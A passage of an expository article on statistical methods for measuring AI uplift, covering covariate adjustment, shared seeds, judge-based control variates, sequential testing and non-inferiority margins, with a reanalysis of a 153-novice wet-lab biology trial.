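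Suppose 100 people take a pretest and then a main test, and half of them use AI on the main test. Scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 20 points and ρ is 0.6, so θ is also 0.6. The AI group averages 62 on the main test and the other group 52, a difference of 10 points. But the AI group also averaged 5 points more on the pretest, 51 against 46. The adjustment subtracts 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so the adjusted uplift is 7 points. The standard error falls from 4.0 points to 4.0 × √(1 − 0.36) = 3.2, and the minimum detectable effect falls from 11.2 to 9.0. Without the pretest, the same precision would require 156 people.

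Some studies subtract the whole pretest score from the final score, which sets θ to 1. If both scores have the same variance and their correlation is ρ, the difference has 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the final score. At a correlation of 0.6, that is 80% of the original variance, compared with 64% under the best θ. At correlations below 0.5, subtracting the pretest score gives a higher variance than ignoring it.

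The next table shows how many people each design needs to match a study of 100 people in separate groups without a pretest. These numbers hold if the pretest predicts the outcome as well as one crossover session predicts the other.

| Correlation | Variance left after adjustment | People needed with a pretest | People needed in a crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 91 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 64 | 20 |
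| 0.8 | 36% | 36 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 19 | 5 |

A crossover reduces the number of participants needed far more than a pretest does, but its main weakness is that what people learn from the AI can carry over into their unaided work. A pretest avoids this problem because everyone takes it without AI, before the AI is introduced.

However, the pretest takes time. If it is as long as the main session, testing 64 people takes the equivalent of 128 sessions, compared with 100 sessions for 100 people without a pretest. At that length, a pretest reduces the total only if its correlation with the main-session score is above 0.71. If it is a quarter as long and the correlation is still 0.6, the total falls to the equivalent of 80 sessions. A pretest also makes sense when suitable participants are scarce, as they may be in a study of trained biologists.

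### How much a covariate can remove

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic only if the pretest and the main test both measure skill fairly well. In the earlier example, people's pass probabilities averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the main test is a single pass-or-fail task, a ten-task pretest correlates with it at only 0.32 and removes 10% of the variance. If the main test also has ten tasks, the correlation is 0.66 and the pretest removes 43%.

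A longer pretest would help, but only up to a limit. Even if the investigator knew each person's exact pass probability, adjusting for it would remove only 16% of the variance with a single task and 66% with ten, because the rest comes from chance variation in each person's results. A study with a single pass-or-fail outcome therefore gains more from adding tasks to the main session than from improving the pretest.

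In *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, Najmi and Keselman (2026) prove a general version of this limit, that no function of the covariates can remove the part of the outcome that the covariates don't predict. They also derive the best function to subtract, which is a weighted average of the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. If only a small share of people get the treatment, most of the noise comes from that group, so the prediction for treated people gets most of the weight.

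The covariate must also be measured before the treatment, or at least be something the treatment can't change. For example, adjusting for the time people spent on the task could remove part of the uplift, because AI may improve performance by changing that time.

### Regression, stratification and machine learning

Regression adjustment gives nearly the same answer as CUPED. The investigator fits a linear model that predicts the outcome from the pretest and from whether the person had AI assistance. The coefficient on assistance is the estimated uplift. Companies differ mainly in how they estimate the slope on the pretest. According to Zhang and colleagues, Booking, Statsig and Walmart estimate one slope from all users together, while Meta and Microsoft estimate a separate slope for each group.

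The choice between a single covariate slope and a separate slope for each group matters when the groups are unequal in size and AI assistance changes how well the covariate predicts the outcome. At ByteDance, using a single slope more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments. Separate slopes avoid this increase in large samples. In a trial with two equal groups, the estimates are nearly the same either way.

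Stratification uses the covariate before the experiment instead of afterward. Researchers sort people into bands by pretest score, randomize within each band, and average the uplift over the bands. This keeps the two groups similar from the start and doesn't assume a straight-line relationship between pretest score and outcome, but it ignores differences within a band. Adding regression can correct for those differences.

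Machine-learned predictors can use many covariates, such as education, experience and earlier scores. A flexible model can memorize the outcomes it was trained on, so Najmi and Keselman use cross-fitting. They divide the participants into several parts, train the model on all but one, and use its predictions to adjust the results of the part left out. They repeat this for every part and average the estimates.

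In *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments*, Pankratev (2026) simulated experiments that switch a whole city region between treatments from hour to hour. CUPED, which adjusts for past behavior, removed about 20% of the variance, while CUPAC, which uses a machine-learned prediction instead, removed 75%. Most of the difference came from the quality of the covariate. The standard error fell to 0.85 times its unadjusted value when the prediction explained 15% of the variation in outcomes, and to 0.26 times when it explained 75%.

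These gains are unlikely to transfer to a trial with 100 people, which has little data for training a model. In a regression of that size, each useless covariate also adds about 1% to the variance, and 20 would add about a quarter. Adjusting for one good pretest, chosen before the results are in, is usually safer.

More precision also does harm when the estimate is biased. In Pankratev's simulations with severe carryover, the bias was larger than the true effect and reversed the sign of the estimate. The most precise method produced a significant effect in the wrong direction 38% of the time, compared with 11% for the unadjusted analysis.

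### Why paired agent studies gain little

If an agent attempts every task under both conditions, the covariate means X̄(with) and X̄(without) are equal, so the correction is zero. For a claim about only those tasks, the remaining variance comes from differences between runs of the same task, which task characteristics can't predict.

For a claim about tasks of that kind, a covariate can still help, but it has to predict the uplift rather than the difficulty. Zhang, Wan and Qin (2025), in *Bridging Control Variates and Regression Adjustment in A/B Testing*, draw the same distinction for users. If they are a random sample of a larger population, the sample's average covariate can differ from the population's by chance, and the investigator can correct for that:

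adjusted uplift = average paired difference − θ × (average X in the study − average X in the population)

Suppose instructions for a software library raise the success rate by 20 percentage points on tasks that need the library and have no effect on the rest. Half of all tasks in the population need it, but by chance 60 of the 100 in the study do. The study would show an average uplift of 12 points. Subtracting 20 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 2 points gives the true average of 10.

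If r is the correlation between the covariate and the true uplift on each task, the adjustment reduces ω² to (1 − r²)ω² and does not change the run variance. The next table assumes a study of 100 tasks in which the covariate explains half of the task-effect variance.

| Example | Runs per task and condition | Standard error without covariate | Standard error with covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100-task study | 1 | 5.4 points | 5.1 points |
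| Original 100-task study | 10 | 2.7 points | 2.2 points |
| Uneven set | 1 | 5.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Uneven set | 10 | 4.5 points | 3.3 points |

Adjusting for a covariate that predicts the uplift is worthwhile only when the uplift is uneven across tasks or the study has already averaged out most of the run noise. Such a covariate is also hard to find. Zhang and Long's random forest was barely better than guessing at predicting where a skill would lower the score. The investigator also has to know the covariate's average over the population of tasks. A firm with a log of all its jobs could calculate this average, but the builders of a public benchmark usually have no list of the tasks it represents.

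Ordinary adjustment for difficulty is more useful when people do each task only once. In a trial like METR's, which randomized developers' own tasks, the covariate could be the developer's forecast of how long each task would take, if the developer made it before learning whether AI was allowed.

### Sharing random seeds

A seed fixes the random numbers that a model uses to pick each token. If the investigator uses the same seed in both conditions, a lucky draw tends to help both and cancels in the difference. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, call this coupled generation. A common sampling method adds a random number to the log of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. With shared random numbers, two models that assign similar probabilities will usually pick the same token.

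Suppose a model has to answer a question with one of two words, and is right 40% of the time without an aid and 50% of the time with it. The expected uplift is 10 percentage points whether or not the two runs share random numbers. If the runs use independent random numbers, exactly one of the two answers is right half the time, and the variance of the paired difference is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. If they share random numbers, every draw that gives the right answer without the aid also gives it with the aid. The results then differ only 10% of the time, always in favor of the aid, and the variance falls to 0.09.

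Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single letter. Comparing two small Llama models on college computer science questions took 40% fewer samples for the same error. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as compressed versions of one model, and was essentially zero for very different models.

Agent runs are much longer than one letter. With extra instructions in the prompt, the two runs soon produce different text, and after that the same random numbers apply to different choices. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations. If an intervention changes who gets infected, later events use different numbers from the shared sequence, even though both simulations started from the same seed. The paper proposes tying each random number to a particular event instead of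 its place in the sequence. That works for events such as a person's recovery, but two agents that have taken different approaches to a task may have few events in common.

Shared seeds are worth trying for short answers from a model that the investigator runs directly, but they will probably help little with long agent runs. Each task should have its own seed, because a single seed for the whole test can link the answers to different questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that one shared seed pushed a model's answers toward the same letters throughout a test. The share of each letter varied between repeats about 12 times as much as expected by chance, although the number of correct answers did not vary more than expected.

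In some games, an investigator can measure luck directly. In poker, for example, winning with excellent cards shows less skill than winning with poor ones, and the average value of a deal is known or can be estimated. Subtracting the luck of the deal makes the result less noisy without changing its expected value. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines corrections of this kind with early stopping and reports a 74-fold reduction in the cost of evaluating agents. Luck can't be measured this way in most agent tasks, because no one knows how much each randomly chosen token helped or hurt.

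### Graded scores instead of pass or fail

A pass-or-fail score treats a near miss like a complete failure. A graded score, such as the share of steps completed or tests passed, keeps more of the information. Suppose people's performance follows a bell curve, the aid shifts everyone up by the same small amount, and anyone above a threshold passes. A study that records only passes then needs more participants than one that records the full score:

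| Share of people who pass | Participants needed, relative to the full score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times as many |
| 10% | 2.9 times as many |
| 2% | 8.4 times as many |

Graded scores therefore reduce the required sample size most when success is rare, as it is when novices attempt difficult laboratory work. In a small study of such a task, everyone may fail both with and without AI, so a pass-or-fail score cannot show any uplift.

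The saving depends on each score adding information that the others don't. If ten tests always pass or fail together, the share passed tells us no more than a single pass-or-fail result. The larger problem is that partial progress may not lead to success. An aid could help novices through the first five of ten steps but be useless for the last one, so the average graded score would rise while the chance of finishing stayed at zero. In a safety assessment, an uplift in partial progress is a reason to examine the remaining steps closely, and the investigator should report the pass rate alongside the graded score.

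Graded scores also need a different test from McNemar's, and Kotawala recommends a bootstrap that resamples tasks. In simulations with graded scores, the number of tasks this bootstrap needed was within 6% of the number given by the usual formula. Kotawala did not measure how many tasks graded scores save on real benchmarks.

### Cheap judgments as control variates

Sometimes the expensive part of a study is the grading. An expert may need hours to check a laboratory protocol, while a language model can grade it in seconds but makes systematic errors. The investigator can use the model's grades as a control variate, a cheap quantity whose average is known and that correlates with the expensive one. The model grades everything, experts grade a random sample, and the sample shows how to correct the result:

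adjusted estimate = expert average in the sample − θ × (model average in the sample − model average over everything)

Suppose a model grades an agent's work on 1,000 tasks under both conditions, and its grades show an uplift of 15 points. On 100 tasks that experts also grade, the uplift is 18 points by the model's grades and 12 by the experts'. Because 18 is higher than 15, the sample seems to contain tasks with unusually large uplift. If θ is 0.5, the adjusted estimate is 12 − 0.5 × (18 − 15) = 10.5 points. The estimate would be the same if the model overstated the uplift by 6 points on every task, because that error would be in both the 18 and the 15 and would cancel.

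This is CUPED's formula in another setting, and researchers in several fields found it independently. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces it to survey sampling in the 1970s, research on missing data in the 1990s and, more recently, machine learning, where it is called prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed coefficient, even when the automatic grades are biased.

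The share of expert grades saved is at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the model's grades and the experts', so halving the experts' work requires a correlation of at least 0.71. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) measured smaller savings when estimating how often people prefer one chatbot's answer to another's. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on such pairs, the best unmodified judges saved 12.2% of the human votes on average, and a judge with extra training on votes about other chatbots saved 24.8%. On a second dataset, MT Bench, the best savings were 11.9% without the extra training and 12.6% with it.

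These methods usually help even less when estimating uplift. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared automatic judges with expert labels on recordings of web agents. Adding a judge improved the estimate of one agent's success rate as much as collecting 64% more labels would have. For the difference between two agents on the same tasks, the gain was equivalent to only 30% more labels. The agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, so taking the difference removes much of the variation the judge could have predicted, but a smaller share of the judge's errors. With 80 labeled tasks, the judge made the interval for the difference 13% narrower. When Li fixed the coefficient at 1 instead of estimating it, the interval was wider than with no judge. On a set of coding tasks, the best interval was only 5% narrower.

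A judge's errors can also differ between the two conditions. Li found that judges accepted more failed patches from stronger coding agents, even on the same tasks. In one comparison, the newer agent's true success rate was 0.4 points lower, but two judges put it 8.0 and 9.6 points higher. An aid that makes an agent's work look more professional could mislead a judge in the same way.

Experts have to grade work from both conditions. When Li instead corrected each new agent's score using the judge's error rates on the previous version, the average error of the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The method can still be useful with fresh labels for both agents. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) found that regression on paired judgments can improve estimates of the gap between web agents when reference labels are few.

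A simpler use of the automatic scores is to decide which work the experts should check, for example by sampling equally from work with high, medium and low scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with this and adding a statistical correction only if it improves the result enough to be worthwhile. Neither approach reduces the number of tasks or runs that a study needs.

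### Checking the results before the study ends

A/B tests produce results continuously, so it is tempting to check them every day and stop as soon as the difference is significant. Agent studies invite the same habit, because an investigator can always run another 50 tasks. The 5% false positive rate applies to one check at a planned size. Each further check gives chance another opportunity to cross the cutoff:

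| Equally spaced checks | False positive rate for a useless aid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of checks, a useless aid would eventually produce a significant result.

An investigator who plans a few checks of the results in advance can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by using a stricter cutoff. With five equally spaced checks, the cutoff at each one is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. The study has to allow for about 23% more tasks to keep 80% power, but it can stop early if the uplift is large.

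An always-valid test lets the investigator check the results after every task without deciding in advance when to stop. Kotawala's version works like a series of bets on the discordant pairs. If the aid is useless, each pair is like a fair coin toss, as in McNemar's test, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Someone who starts with $1 then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The investigator can therefore reject the hypothesis that the aid is useless as soon as the balance reaches $20, with a false positive rate of at most 5%.

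The right bet depends on how lopsided the split is, which the investigator doesn't know, so Kotawala divides the starting dollar equally among 98 strategies, each suited to a different split. In the 100-task study, the 20–10 split would turn $1 into about $1.17. If the split stayed at two to one, the total would reach about $4.60 at 40–20 and pass $20 at 60–30. An ordinary McNemar test using the normal approximation would already be significant at 24–12, if the study had been planned to end there.

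In Kotawala's reanalysis of MMLU-Pro, the always-valid test required 2.15 times as many questions. For a fixed number of questions, the minimum detectable effect is therefore about 1.5 times as large. Under this test, MMLU-Pro had too few questions to separate five of the nine pairs of neighboring models with 80% power, up from four.

The data for the fifth pair seem to cross the always-valid threshold, although Kotawala writes that they do not. One model was right on 1,680 questions that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on 1,454. Under the betting rule, those counts turn $1 into about $79. The pair narrowly misses the requirement for 80% power, which is stricter than reaching significance once.

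When a study can keep collecting data, the increase in sample size is also less of a drawback than the factor of 2.15 suggests. In Kotawala's simulations, the always-valid test stopped after an average of 1.84 to 2.32 times the ordinary sample size, but it detected the effect 97% to 100% of the time. An ordinary test would need 1.88 times as many tasks to raise its power from 80% to 97%.

Stopping an uplift study early creates two further problems. The estimate tends to be too high, because a run of lucky results makes stopping more likely, so the investigator should report an interval that accounts for the stopping rule. An early result also may not hold for the remaining tasks if the easiest tasks or those from one project come first, so the investigator should randomize the task order.

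## What a finding of no uplift can show

When a study finds no statistically significant difference, the AI assistance may have no effect, or the study may have been too small to show one. In the 100-person study from the first section, the standard error of the difference was 9.9 percentage points. If both groups had succeeded equally often, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about −19 to 19 points. A developer could therefore truthfully report "no significant uplift" for a model that raises success from 40% to 55%.

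To show that uplift is small, an investigator has to rule out any uplift large enough to matter. This requires a different test from the one used to detect uplift, often a larger sample, and a decision in advance about how much uplift is too much.

### Which mistake costs more

The usual conventions allow a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, so they treat a false positive as the worse error. In a safety assessment, missing a real effect may be worse. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that overlooking a model that helps a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false positive. They recommend at least 95% power, at the 5% significance level, to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Raising power from 80% to 95% requires 1.66 times as many participants.

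An investigator who can't recruit more people can still move the cutoff to make one kind of error less likely and the other more likely. Suppose a study has 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, there is an even chance that the model provides the uplift in question, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Cutoff (standard errors) | False alarms if there is no uplift | Misses if there is uplift | Expected cost (one false alarm = 1) |
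|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 20% | 1.03 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 11% | 0.62 |
| 0.84 | 20% | 5% | 0.35 |

Under these assumptions, the conventional cutoff leads to about three times the expected loss of one that allows 20% false alarms. Different losses or odds would favor a different cutoff. False alarms also do harm, because extra safeguards can make a model refuse legitimate scientific questions.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims. A study with 80% power at the 5% level has only 50% power at the 0.5% level. The stricter level makes sense for a claim that an AI tool raises productivity, but it makes a dangerous uplift easier to miss. The two recommendations conflict less if investigators treat "the model causes uplift" and "the uplift is negligible" as separate claims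 that each need evidence, and treat a study that supports neither as inconclusive.

### The margin and the upper limit

The equivalence margin is the largest uplift that would still count as negligible, and researchers fix it in advance. An equivalence test checks whether the true effect lies between minus and plus the margin. Statisticians call this test TOST, short for "two one-sided tests".

A safety assessment usually needs only the upper half of an equivalence test, which is a non-inferiority test. The name comes from medicine, where a new treatment may be cheaper or gentler than the old one. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) explains that such a treatment passes if the confidence interval rules out a loss of effectiveness larger than the margin. For a dangerous task, the interval has to rule out a gain from AI assistance larger than the margin.

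The test starts by assuming that the uplift is at least as large as the margin, then looks for evidence against that. The investigator concludes that the uplift is smaller than the margin if

estimated uplift + 1.64 × standard error < margin

A study clears a model if the upper limit of its one-sided 95% interval for uplift (also the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval) is below the margin, the smallest uplift considered dangerous. If the true uplift equals the margin, this happens in only 5% of studies, so the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model is at most 5%. Power is then the chance of clearing a harmless model. A small study rarely clears even a harmless model, because its interval is so wide that the upper limit is usually above the margin.

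The table shows how to read five hypothetical results with a margin of 5 points.

| Estimated uplift | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | The uplift is below the margin |
| 3 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | There is uplift, and it is below the margin |
| 1 point | −6 to 8 | Inconclusive |
| 6 points | 2 to 10 | There is uplift, but it could be above or below the margin |
| 9 points | 6 to 12 | The uplift is above the margin |

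The first and third studies have the same nonsignificant estimate, but only the first shows that the uplift is small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) likewise calls a result inconclusive when its interval crosses the margin. The second study passes even though it found a real increase, because only the upper limit counts under the CONSORT guidelines for medical trials, as *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations* describes them.

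CAP-IT, a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia, allowed the lighter treatment to be up to 8 points worse. The difference between treatments was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. Because the whole interval was within the 8-point margin, the researchers could conclude that the lighter treatment was not unacceptably worse. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses the trial as a reference point for its own tests.

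Investigators have to set the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, they can choose one that the result already satisfies. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* adds that they should justify the margin from existing literature or clinical relevance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises tying it to something concrete, such as an energy budget, instead of picking a round number. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls the limits it derives from its own data "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence. One of its comparisons could exclude only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, so the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

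The margin also has to suit the size of the study. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) compared agent setups on 40 tasks with a margin of 10 points in either direction. The estimated differences were −10.0 and −9.6 points under two versions of the analysis, so neither came close to showing equivalence. Even an estimated difference of zero might not have shown it, because with the variances of the original 100-task study and one run per task, 40 tasks would give a 90% interval of about ±14 points, which is wider than the margin.

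Flaws in how a study is designed or run can make a finding of no uplift more likely. If control participants secretly use AI, or treated participants ignore it, the groups become more alike and the upper limit on uplift falls. A task so hard that nobody succeeds has the same effect. In an ordinary trial, these flaws make it harder to show that a treatment works, but in a non-inferiority trial they make it easier to claim safety.

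### How many people it takes to clear a model

Suppose 6% of people succeed at a task both with and without a model, and the margin is 5 points. For 80% power at the one-sided 5% level,

people per group = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.05² = 279

In a study of that size, the standard error is 2.0 points, so the investigator can clear the model only if the observed uplift is below about 1.7 points. If 17 people succeed without the model, the limit is 21 successes with it.

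For 95% power, the required sample rises to 489 people per group. A true uplift of 2 points is still within the margin, but the study then needs 894 people per group because the true value is only 3 points from the edge of the margin.

Agent studies can reach this precision more easily. If the variances match those of the original 100-task study, ruling out an uplift of 5 points takes 718 tasks with one run per condition, or 183 tasks with ten runs.

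### Rare successes

When success is rare, a small absolute uplift can be a large relative one. If 1% of people succeed without a model, ruling out an uplift of 5 percentage points still leaves open the possibility that the model makes them nearly six times as likely to succeed. Investigators may therefore prefer to rule out a doubling of the success rate. The table compares the two goals, assuming the model has no effect, again with 80% power at the one-sided 5% level.

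| Success rate in both groups | People per group to rule out a 5-point rise | People per group to rule out a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 792 | 103 |
| 6% | 279 | 404 |
| 2% | 97 | 1,262 |
| 1% | about 50 | 2,548 |

As success becomes rarer, it gets easier to rule out a 5-percentage-point rise in the success rate but harder to rule out a doubling. The figures are approximate at the lowest rates, where a group may have two or fewer successes. If none of 77 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.8%.

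Tests for harmful model outputs have the same difficulty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. A risky model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass this test 59% of the time, and an acceptable model with half that rate would pass 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77 = 0.77, so a pass should lower a 50% prior probability that the model is risky only to about 44%.

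The number of harmless answers needed to reduce the likelihood ratio to τ is approximately

n = −ln τ / (p × (1 − r))

where p is the risky model's rate of harm and r is the acceptable model's rate as a fraction of it. With p = 0.001 and r = 0.5, reducing the ratio to 1 in 20 takes about 6,000 prompts. If harm is ten times rarer, it takes 60,000.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for an eight-week study in summer 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks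 that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI achieved it, compared with five without.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
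| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant, though cell culture came closest. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, so this is suggestive evidence. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole study period.

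Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. This is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent comparisons, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Under a Bayesian model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* places more weight on this kind of detail than on formal tests, but a person can get further through a task without finishing it.

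A second Bayesian analysis combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It estimated that AI made success on the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability of some benefit. Fewer people in the AI group finished the sequence, but the estimate is above 1 because the model also uses results from the individual tasks on which that group did better. For a typical new task of this kind, the model estimated a ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

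These results support a modest benefit better than no benefit. But Hong and colleagues chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are similar. The combined analysis's limit of 2.62 applies to one typical task, not to the whole sequence.

### Why the trial had less power than planned

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. About 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that gain in a one-sided test at the 5% level. They expected more than half of the internet group to succeed at molecular cloning and 42% to succeed at virus production, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%.

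Forecasters and experts also expected more success than participants achieved. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them before the results were known. The median forecasts were success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8% and 16%.

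With so few successes, even a large relative gain means only a few more successes. The internet group had five, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 (17%) for Fisher's exact test to give a significant result. Doubling the odds of success would raise the rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, or nine or ten people. Tripling them would raise it to 17.4%, or about 13.

Using the internet group's success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. These figures seem slightly high for the test they used, Fisher's exact test, which has power closer to 24% and 59%. The trial as planned was well powered for an assumed odds ratio of 2.9, so the low success rate alone was enough to leave it underpowered.

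Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate above that of the group without AI, 7.8% to 6.6%.

### Which uplifts the result excludes

The 95% interval for the difference has an upper limit of 6.9 points, and the interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The table compares several possible uplifts with those upper limits.

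| Possible uplift | Gain in points | Ratio | Excluded as a difference? | Excluded as a ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: 18.8% to 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 | Yes | No |
| Median forecasts: 12% to 27% | 15.0 | 2.25 | Yes | No |
| 5-point gain: 6.6% to 11.6% | 5.0 | 1.76 | No | No |
| Odds doubled: 6.6% to 12.3% | 5.8 | 1.88 | No | No |
| Odds tripled: 6.6% to 17.4% | 10.9 | 2.65 | Yes | Yes, barely |
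| Fivefold: 6.6% to 32.9% | 26.3 | 5.00 | Yes | Yes |

The trial rules out the planned gain in percentage points but not the planned ratio. If 4% of novices succeed without AI, for example, a 2.15-fold increase would bring the rate to 8.6%, a gain of only 4.6 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. By that standard, the trial's result is clearly negative, but for someone worried about a doubling, it is inconclusive.

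With a one-sided test, the upper confidence limit on the uplift is 5.4 points, so the trial would rule out a 10-point uplift but narrowly fail to rule out a 5-point one. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a benefit and set no equivalence margin, so this limit excludes larger uplifts but does not establish equivalence.

The result also depends on how dropouts are counted. The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or attended too few sessions as failures unless they had already succeeded. This tends to make the groups look alike, so it is a cautious choice for claiming that AI helps, but not for claiming that it is safe. When only the 128 regular attenders are analyzed, the upper limit of the two-sided interval rises from 6.9 to 8.2 points. Secret AI use in the control group is a smaller concern, because only four of its 76 members reported any, and excluding them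 did not change the conclusions.

### Power calculated after the result

After a nonsignificant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their study would have had if the true effect equaled the observed one. Berg, Christensen and Ried‐Larsen (2023), in *The corruption of power*, describe this as an old habit, usually meant to show that the sample was too small. The calculation adds nothing to the p-value, because the observed effect and its standard error determine both. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* gives the example of a p-value of exactly 0.05, where the estimate equals the cutoff and the observed power is therefore 50%. A larger p-value always means lower observed power, as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* also notes.

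In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group did slightly worse, so the observed power of a one-sided test for a benefit is about 2%. This figure adds no information beyond the observed effect, and it would be the same whether the reader cared about detecting a doubling or a tenfold increase.

The figures of 36% and 73% use effects that Hong and colleagues specified and take only the baseline from the data. They show that a trial like this one would often miss a doubling of the odds. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* argues that the interval is more useful once the results are in. Power describes all the results a trial might have produced, whereas the interval uses the one it did produce, so this trial can exclude a tripling of the odds even though it had a substantial chance of missing one.

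### Models from mid-2025

When the trial began on June 26, 2025, the AI group could use GPT-4.5, o3, o4-mini and the GPT-4 series from OpenAI, the Gemini 2.5 family from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic. The group got GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the result doesn't depend on those safeguards.

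In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025. Righetti also warns that trials may understate what people could do with the same models, because many participants are slow to learn how to use them well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

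There is now direct evidence that the models' mistakes held people back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND examined participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that the mid-2025 models made consequential errors that 2026 models no longer make, and gave worse answers than 2026 models when questions were poorly written. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore only part of the problem, and a new trial could find more uplift.

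Test scores have also risen. SecureBio reports that a pre-release model outperformed every expert on a virology test, and Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports that GPT-6 Astra interprets routine laboratory data better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

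Higher scores don't prove that novices now get more help in the laboratory. Before the 2025 trial, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found large gains for novices, but on computer-based work. Still, a developer can't use the trial's upper limit to judge a model from late 2026 safe, because the models tested in the trial made errors that newer ones avoid.

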